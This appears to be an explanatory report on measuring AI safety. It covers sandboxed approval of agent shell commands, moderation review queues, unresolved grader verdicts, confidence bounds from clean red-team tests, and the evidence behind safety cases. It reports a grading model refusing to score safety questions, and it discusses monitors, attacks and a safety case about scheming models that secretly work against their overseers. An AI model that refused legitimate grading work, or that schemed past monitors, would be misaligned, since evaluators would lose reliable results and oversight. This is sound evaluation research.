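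### Context that software can fetch

Ordinary software can sometimes look up the missing fact, so neither the user nor the agent has to supply it. For example, the command `git reset --hard` discards any work that the user hasn't committed to version control, which could be nothing or a day's work. Before such a command runs, auto mode's classifier now gets the output of `git status`, which lists uncommitted changes. For a command that uploads code, Anthropic has the classifier check whether the destination is public, private or trusted, since an upload that is routine in one repository can be a leak in another.

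Codex's reviewer can also make read-only checks to gather missing context, though OpenAI says it rarely does. These checks take little time and don't tire people with questions.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much this kind of context helps. Their system, Caper, runs each shell command in a sandbox without network access before anyone approves it. Caper records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it tried to make. A language model then judges the command from a short report of these effects. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes. If not, Caper undoes them and tells the agent why.

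Their example is `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds the program. What `make clean` deletes depends on a file in the project. It might delete only the build folder in one project, but also the source code and its history in another. The command is identical in both, so reading it can't show what it will delete.

To test this, the team built 102 dangerous tasks in which a tool deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each had a harmless twin with the same files, request and command, except that the tool's own code was safe. The same model judged the commands with different information:

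| What the model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Adding the conversation reduced harm but made the model block even more of the harmless twins. The model became more cautious but no better at telling harmful commands from harmless ones, because the conversation didn't contain the fact that mattered. Adding a prediction of the command's effects had the same problem. Observing the effects almost eliminated wrong blocks and kept harm low. This is good evidence that it's better to ask for a specific missing fact than to supply as much text as possible.

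The approach also adds little delay or expense. The sandbox added about half a second to each command the model allowed and 1.5 seconds to each one it blocked. Running Caper cost about 1.9 cents per task, compared with 1.7 cents for the same approver without the report.

These tasks favored Caper, because its designers wrote them and the harm was always a change to a file, which is easy to observe. The gap was smaller on SABER, another team's benchmark of 682 shell tasks with more varied harms. Caper left harm in 6.7 percent of those tasks, compared with 14.8 percent for Claude Code's auto mode, the best of the six other systems. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier and a different company's model as the agent, so this result doesn't measure the product Anthropic ships. Each system ran each task only once.

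SABER gives some idea of what is lost when a blocked agent has to find another way. Without an approval step, the agent completed 57.4 percent of the tasks safely and declined or paused for the user in 9.1 percent. With Caper, it completed 48.6 percent safely and declined or paused in 19.1 percent, so a blocked agent doesn't always recover. On the tasks with hidden damage, however, safe completions rose from 17.6 to 60.8 percent. In one of these tasks, a database migration would also have deleted three tables. After the block, the agent backed up the database and ran only the migration part.

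Observed effects still can't show what the user wanted. A report that a command deleted twelve branches doesn't show whether the user meant all twelve by "clean up old branches". Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox. A tool that depends on the time or on chance may do something different on its next run.

### When the review queue is full

Content moderators often need facts that software can't fetch, but there are far more posts than people to review them, so every post sent to review makes later ones wait longer. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer.

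In their model, an algorithm decides whether to keep or remove each new post and, separately, whether to add it to the review queue. The algorithm has only the post's type to go on, such as "video containing a certain word". A reviewer who reaches the post sees its true harm and reverses the decision if it was wrong. Until then, a wrong decision does damage in every period of the post's lifetime, which is how long people keep viewing it.

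Let *r* be the average loss per period from the algorithm's better guess, which is to keep or remove the post, whichever has the smaller expected loss. It corresponds to the smaller of *pM* and (1 − *p*)*B* in the earlier calculation. If the post has a lifetime of *ℓ* periods, the expected loss is *rℓ* if nobody reviews it and about *rd* if a reviewer reaches it after *d* periods.

Relying entirely on the algorithm or entirely on reviewers can fail. Suppose one post arrives in every period, and reviewers can finish one every two periods on average. The ideal policy sends half the posts to review and loses *rℓ*/2 per post. If the algorithm decides everything, the loss is *rℓ* per post. If every post goes to review, the queue grows by about one post every two periods. Once the wait is longer than a post's lifetime, every review comes too late to help, even though the reviewers are constantly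 working and make no mistakes.

Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that takes the queue into account. It sends a post to review if

*βrℓ* ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting

where *β* is 1 divided by the square root of (the number of types × the longest lifetime). When a reviewer is free, the rule picks the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed, and takes its oldest post.

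Suppose there are four types of post and the longest lifetime is 10,000 periods, so *β* is 0.005. A post with that lifetime and an *r* of 0.4 goes to review if at most 20 posts of its type are waiting. The limit drops to 2 if the algorithm's guess is more reliable and *r* is 0.04, or if *r* is still 0.4 but people view the post for only 1,000 periods. When no posts are waiting, every post goes to review.

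Lykouris and Weng compare each policy's average loss with that of an ideal plan with the same number of reviewers. If the algorithm decides everything, or if reviewers see everything, the gap grows in proportion to the longest lifetime in the worst cases. Under their rule, the gap grows at most with the square root of the lifetime, so a lifetime 100 times as long raises the upper limit on the gap only 10 times. They also prove that no fixed, non-random policy can avoid square-root growth in every setting.

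No single abstention rate is therefore right for a moderation system. Chow's rule uses a fixed loss for abstaining, but here the loss should rise as the review queue grows. An evaluator should request review freely when reviewers have time, and otherwise save its requests for cases where a mistake would do the most harm. A post that lacks its thread can still get a needs-context verdict when the queue is full, but the system should then apply its default because reviewers wouldn't reach the post in time.

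Sending a post to review can also improve later decisions. Lykouris and Weng describe a platform where half the text posts and 95 percent of the videos are harmful. The algorithm has data on text posts, but no video has ever been reviewed. Videos appear only once many text posts are waiting, and the text queue stays longer, so the algorithm almost certainly never picks a video for review. It keeps treating videos as harmless and leaves them all up. The remedy is a separate queue that holds at most one post of a poorly understood type and is reviewed before the others.

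The results are mathematical, with some simulations, and assume that reviewers are always right. But Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had answered. If moderators tire in the same way, a platform should cut back on requests before the queue gets long, because each extra request also makes the other answers less reliable.

The rule also picks posts by queue length rather than urgency. If "I'm going to kill you tonight" is the only post of its type waiting, it could sit behind thousands of borderline insults until morning. A platform using this rule would need a separate priority queue for such threats, with reviewers kept free to handle them.

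## Counting unresolved cases in safety results

Someone adding up the results of a safety test can easily leave out cases that have no verdict, or wrongly count them as passes or failures, without noticing. Such cases include posts still waiting in a review queue and test answers that a grading model refused to score.

### Three rates from one test

Suppose a company puts 1,000 harmful requests to a model and has a grading model judge the answers. The grader finds 40 answers unsafe and 860 safe, and leaves 100 unresolved. The unsafe rate depends on what the company does with those 100:

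| Unresolved answers count as | Calculation | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 40 ÷ 1,000 | 4.0% |
| Nothing (dropped) | 40 ÷ 900 | 4.4% |
| Unsafe | 140 ÷ 1,000 | 14.0% |

The 4.0 percent is the share of answers that the grader confirmed as unsafe, so it is a lower bound on the true rate. It is a fair estimate of that rate only if the company has a separate reason to think the unresolved answers are harmless, such as all 100 being blank.

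Dropping the unresolved answers assumes that they are unsafe about as often as the others. That is reasonable if a network fault made 100 calls fail at random, and the company can check by running them again. It is not reasonable if the grader refuses to grade the worst material. If 60 of the 100 unresolved answers were unsafe, for example, the true rate would be 10 percent, and the company would be reporting less than half of that.

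The 14.0 percent is an upper bound and is usually too pessimistic as an estimate. It is the right figure for a release rule that requires evidence of safety for every answer. It also makes sense if the tested model can cause grading to fail, for example by writing answers too long for the grader to read.

A company should report the range from 4.0 to 14.0 percent alongside whichever single figure it prefers. If a test has *N* cases, of which *U* are unsafe and *R* are unresolved, then:

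*U*/*N* ≤ unsafe rate ≤ (*U* + *R*)/*N*

The width of the range is *R*/*N*, the unresolved share, and a larger test doesn't reduce it. With 900 graded answers, the margin of error from random sampling is about 1.3 percentage points either way. With 90,000, it would be about 0.13 points, but the range would still be ten points wide if a tenth of the answers were unresolved.

The range can also change which of two models looks safer. Suppose a second model gives 60 unsafe answers and 10 unresolved ones. If the company drops the unresolved answers, the first model looks safer, with an unsafe rate of 4.4 percent against 6.1 percent. But the second model's range is only 6.0 to 7.0 percent, and the first model's unsafe rate could be twice as high.

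The company can narrow the range by having people read some of the unresolved answers. If they read a random 50 of the 100 and find 10 unsafe, the range shrinks to between 5.0 and 10.0 percent, and the best estimate is 6.0 percent. If they start with the easy ones instead, the range is still valid, but they can't estimate the rate this way because the sample isn't random.

### Grading failures that went unnoticed

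*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes the training of a small Brazilian Portuguese language model. The team had Claude score answers from 1 to 10 on questions in nine categories, including six questions on safety. Claude refused to score any answer to two of the six. Anthropic's interface returns a refusal as a normal response, not an error, so the team's software did not stop and averaged the other four scores. The team then found the same refusals in all eight of its earlier score files.

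On the four scored questions, the team's final model averaged 9.00 and its strongest rival 9.75. If each missing score could be anything from 1 to 10, the six-question average could be anywhere from 6.3 to 9.3 for the team's model and from 6.8 to 9.8 for the rival. Claude skipped the same two questions for every model, so the reported averages all cover the same four questions. But the skipped questions were probably among the most sensitive, where a difference between the models would matter most. The software now prints the number of scored items beside each average and counts the refusals separately.

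The team also ran a larger test of 218 harmful requests, using a simple rule to recognize refusals. The rule didn't recognize 6 of the answers, or 2.8 percent, as refusals. When people read those six, they found four refusals in unexpected wording and one real failure. Menezes and colleagues therefore report a failure rate of 1 in 218, or 0.46 percent. The sixth answer is unexplained, so a range of 0.46 to 0.92 percent would be safer. The audit also covered only those six answers, so it could lower the failure rate but couldn't reveal harmful answers that the rule had mistaken for refusals.

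Malformed output can remove many more cases. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether grading models change their verdicts when someone rewords a safety policy without changing its meaning. They asked for each verdict in JSON, a structured text format, parsed the replies leniently and allowed up to two retries, but Gemini-3-Flash still produced usable results for only 245 of 300 items. They had given it 300 items, while most of the other models got 200, so that enough usable results would remain. The extra items make up for the lost results in number, but if some kinds of case cause more parsing failures than others, those kinds are still underrepresented.

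Keeman and Keeman (2026) had worse results with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in *aipsy-judge*. They asked seven of these models to grade messages from mental-health, companion and coaching chatbots. Each model had to write out its reasoning and then give its scores in JSON. Three models produced readable scores for only 22, 47 and 56 percent of the items. When only 22 percent of items have readable scores, the range of possible unsafe rates is 78 percentage points wide, so the grades are nearly useless for estimating the unsafe rate.

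A narrow range isn't enough, though, because it is calculated as if the grader's verdicts were correct. Three of the other models nearly always produced readable scores but caught at most 2 percent of the safety failures. One of them, Qwen3-14B, flagged 0.5 percent of 3,000 messages as failures, while the combined scores of three commercial models flagged 14.9 percent. Keeman and Keeman offer their own competing grader, and a single psychologist supplied their human ratings. Their accuracy comparisons therefore need independent confirmation, but the parsing failures are much less open to dispute.

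Their own grader had similar faults during development. On nearly every item, an early version ended its JSON too soon and left out the crisis flag, which marks conversations a person should review. Its agreement with the target labels for crises fell from 0.65 to 0.03, where 0 is chance level. Moving the flag away from the end of the output fixed this. A compressed version of the model cut off about 16 percent of its replies.

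Sometimes the grader gives a clear verdict but the software reads it from the wrong place. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, studied two guard models by comparing the probability that each gives to "safe" and "unsafe" as its next token. One guard writes two line breaks before its verdict, so both labels had almost no probability at the first position. The software compared them there and reported that the guard blocked nothing, when it blocks almost everything.

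This kind of error doesn't crash the software, because there are always two numbers to compare. It resembles the near-zero hate score for a photograph that nobody has checked for hate. Zhang and colleagues now add up the probability on the two labels for every run. If the total is well below 1, they treat the run as a format failure rather than a finding about the guard. They also try to measure whether a guard has recognized harmful content internally. When that measurement doesn't work, they record "unmeasured" instead of "not recognized", because nobody has observed a failure to recognize the content.

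### Separate counts for verdicts, refusals and malformed output

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, have a good system for keeping these failures apart. They tested whether 25 grading models give the same verdict when someone rewords the question, and sorted every call into one of three outcomes:

- A verdict is a reply that the software can match to one of the allowed answers.
- A refusal is a reply that the model's provider marks as declined.
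- Malformed output is a completed reply that the software can't match to any allowed answer.

Providers mark refusals in different ways, so software that recognizes only one company's marker will record no refusals for the others.

The most difficult case was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had to choose the more relevant of two passages from research on COVID-19. There were 250 items, each in two orders and with two wordings, for a total of 1,000 calls:

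| Outcome | Calls | Effect on the agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 583 | The software compares it with the verdict for the other wording |
| Refusal | 249 | The pair drops out |
| Malformed output | 168 | The pair counts as a disagreement |

Combining the last two rows would have led the team to report that 41.7 percent of the replies had formatting problems. The correct figure is 22.4 percent of the 751 calls that Sonnet attempted. Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, refused none of the same prompts, so the refusals reflect how Sonnet treats medical material and don't mean the task was impossible.

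Bellibatlu and colleagues drop refused pairs because Sonnet gave no judgment to compare. If two refusals counted as agreement, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. But dropping them can also skew the score, since rewording a question sometimes changed whether Sonnet answered. The team therefore gives worst-case bounds. Sonnet's agreement score is 0.584, but it could range from 0.486 to 0.746 depending on the missing verdicts.

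The comparison of the three Claude models covers only the 187 items that all three answered in both wordings. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out the items that cause refusals. Someone choosing a grader for medical material needs to know about those items too.

The three outcomes don't include a needs-context verdict. Sonnet replied "UNCLEAR" four times when asked whether a statement was true, and five models did the same when rating summaries. The software counted these replies as malformed because "UNCLEAR" wasn't an allowed answer. In a safety test, this could discard the clearest reports of missing evidence.

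In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 37,660 answers from four models to Chinese safety questions and labeled each one safe, unsafe or disputed. "Disputed" covers ambiguous answers and those on which the annotators can't reach a stable decision. The team published the label for every answer, along with the output of seven automated graders and whether the software could interpret each output. Anyone can therefore recalculate the unsafe rates, counting the disputed answers as either safe or unsafe.

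Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card", a short disclosure that includes the output format, the parsing rule, the number of reruns, the model version and the date. A safety report should also state how many cases were judged safe, unsafe or needs-context, and how many ended in a refusal, a malformed output or a timeout. If these counts don't add up to the number of cases attempted, the software has lost some. Data-checking software also needs a rule for its own failures. In JudgeSense, a check fails if it can't read its data, so it can't be mistaken for one that found nothing wrong.

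### What a clean test can prove

Even when every case is resolved, a test with no failures doesn't show that a model never fails. If a model fails at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The limit is approximately 3/*n* for *n* clean trials, which is about 1 percent for 300 trials and 0.1 percent for 3,000.

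A few unresolved cases can raise the limit a lot. The table assumes 300 trials in which the grader found no failures:

| Unresolved trials | Limit if they are dropped | Limit if they all count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| 30 | 1.1% | 13% |

Dropping unresolved trials hardly changes the upper limit on the failure rate, so a reader who sees only "no failures, upper limit 1 percent" can't tell whether the grader resolved every trial or left one in ten unresolved.

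The formula also requires the trials to be independent. If 300 prompts are 15 rewordings each of 20 requests, and the model treats all the rewordings of a request alike, the company effectively has 20 trials and the limit is about 14 percent. Real tests have this problem to some degree. For example, the 250 items in the COVID-19 test came from only 50 topics.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean test should change someone's mind. Suppose a model's harm rate is either *p* or half of *p*. After *n* clean trials, the odds that it is the higher rate change by this factor:

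[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, has 520 of them. If both rates seem equally likely before the test, a clean result on 520 prompts gives:

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Factor | Chance of the higher rate after a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.073 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% |

A clean test result is strong evidence against a common failure but almost no evidence against a rare one. According to Kaur, if a category of harm has a 1 percent rate, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying it below 5 percent. But if a laboratory can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds of the higher of two possible failure rates when that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur also compared eight existing sets of tests with these limits and found them adequate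 for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

What one failure in 520 prompts suggests depends on which failure rates are being compared. If the rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, one failure favors the lower rate, because the higher one would produce about five failures. If they are 0.01 and 0.005 percent, one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a test with no failures lowers those odds by only 3 percent. One unresolved case in a test for a rare harm may therefore matter more than the other 519 combined, and someone should read it before anyone reports a clean result.

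A laboratory can also use better tests instead of more prompts. Suppose an attack would succeed against a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and against a safe one 10 percent of the time. One failed attack would then reduce the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A laboratory would need about 4,400 fixed prompts to get the same evidence if they reveal harm at a rate of 0.1 percent. But if the attack also works on 90 percent of safe models, its failure is no evidence. Kaur chose these success rates as illustrations. A laboratory would have to estimate its own, which may be hard for harms that no model has yet caused.

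### Results whose records are too thin

A reader may also need to know what happened inside a test run. Suppose two companies each report that their monitor stopped every attack in 300 runs. The first kept records of the agent's tool calls, its permissions and what the monitor could see, while the second recorded only "stopped" for each run. If someone later asks whether the attacks failed because of the monitor or because a tool was broken, only the first company can answer.

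*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a score for this and an explicit verdict of "insufficient evidence". Its tool examines the log of an agent's run and produces an "Evidence Sufficiency Card" for each decision. The card is based on questions such as what the agent did, what it was allowed to do, who was responsible, and whether the agent might have realized it was in a test. Another question is whether someone could replay the decision with one condition changed, such as what the monitor could see.

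Solozobov scored four sets of existing logs that looked much the same on the surface, and the scores ranged from 0.458 to 0.833 out of 1. None of the logs met the conditions for a replay. In a synthetic example, a release check blocked a run whose log scored 0.542 and passed a version with more detailed logging that scored 0.667.

This shows that software can enforce a rule about evidence, but there were no new model runs, and nobody has tested whether claims with higher scores are more often true. A total score can also hide a serious gap, because a log that scores 0.667 could be missing the one fact that the safety claim depends on. A release check should therefore require each essential fact individually, as the gates for agent actions do with required documents.

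Claims that a model cannot do something are especially hard to support. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind presented a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) about scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. They argued that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human expert, and they tested models for both. Solozobov objects that safety cases of this kind assert that their evidence is sufficient without measuring whether it is.

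Kaur's formula shows that failing a stealth test is strong evidence of inability only if a capable model would probably have passed. Suppose an incapable model passes 10 percent of the time. If a capable one passes 90 percent of the time, a single failure divides the odds that the model is capable by nine. If unclear instructions or a broken tool reduce the capable model's pass rate to 30 percent, a failure cuts those odds by only about 22 percent. A safety case is therefore much stronger if the developer can show that the test detects the ability in a model, or a person, known to have it.

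### How METR and OpenAI state their doubts

In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and called none of them robust. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Publishing all three estimates conveys METR's doubts more honestly than choosing one would, and it lets people compare the figures with their own thresholds. A company still has to decide which precautions the figures justify.

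OpenAI has expressed its doubts through its classification of models by how dangerous their capabilities could be. Models at the "High" or "Critical" level get extra safeguards. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. The precaution with Astra was justified, but one case can't show how often such precautions are.

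Unlike a set of estimates, a precautionary classification settles what to do while the evidence is incomplete. But it can hide how strong the evidence is, because a model that barely raises suspicion gets the same label as one that almost certainly crosses the threshold. Similarly, "cannot rule out" could be true of nearly any powerful model that nobody has tested thoroughly. The phrase is more useful if the company also states which result would settle the question, who can produce it, and what restrictions apply until then, as in a good needs-context verdict.

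### Who has to prove what

Suppose a regulator allows an unsafe rate of at most 5 percent on the test of 1,000 answers. The range is 4.0 to 14.0 percent, so the model may or may not meet the limit. The decision depends on whether the company must prove that the model meets the limit or the regulator must prove that it doesn't. This burden of proof wouldn't matter if the limit were 3 percent or 15 percent, because the whole range would be on one side of the limit.

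There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the company. It controls the model, the test and the logs, so it can usually supply the missing evidence more easily than anyone else. If unresolved cases counted in its favor, it would benefit from poor logging and unreliable graders. When the potential harm is severe and permanent, waiting for others to prove the danger may also let the harm happen first. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults follows similar logic.

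The main argument on the other side is that safety can be impossible to prove. Below Kaur's limit, no feasible set of prompts can provide the required evidence, so a rule that demanded it would block every model, including safe ones that would have benefited people. The company may also not be responsible for the missing evidence. For example, the Brazilian team's model did not cause Claude's refusal to score two questions. If regulators or companies treat every doubt as a danger, almost everything will get a precautionary label, and the labels won't help anyone decide where safeguards are most needed.

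The impossibility argument is right about tests with fixed prompts, but it doesn't justify moving the burden of proof to the regulator. For rare harms, the same calculation that makes safety impossible to prove also means that a clean record provides almost no reassurance. Kaur proposes requiring other kinds of evidence in these categories instead of larger benchmarks. A company can meet that requirement, for example by showing that its access controls and monitoring would contain the harm even if the model were capable of it. A precautionary classification works in a similar way, because the company accepts the safeguards without waiting for proof of the danger.

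A few reviewers could read the 100 unresolved answers in a day or two and resolve many of them. The company should pay for that review before it argues about who bears the burden. If some answers remain unresolved because the policy is unclear, the regulator is better placed to settle them, since it wrote the limit and can say what counts as unsafe.
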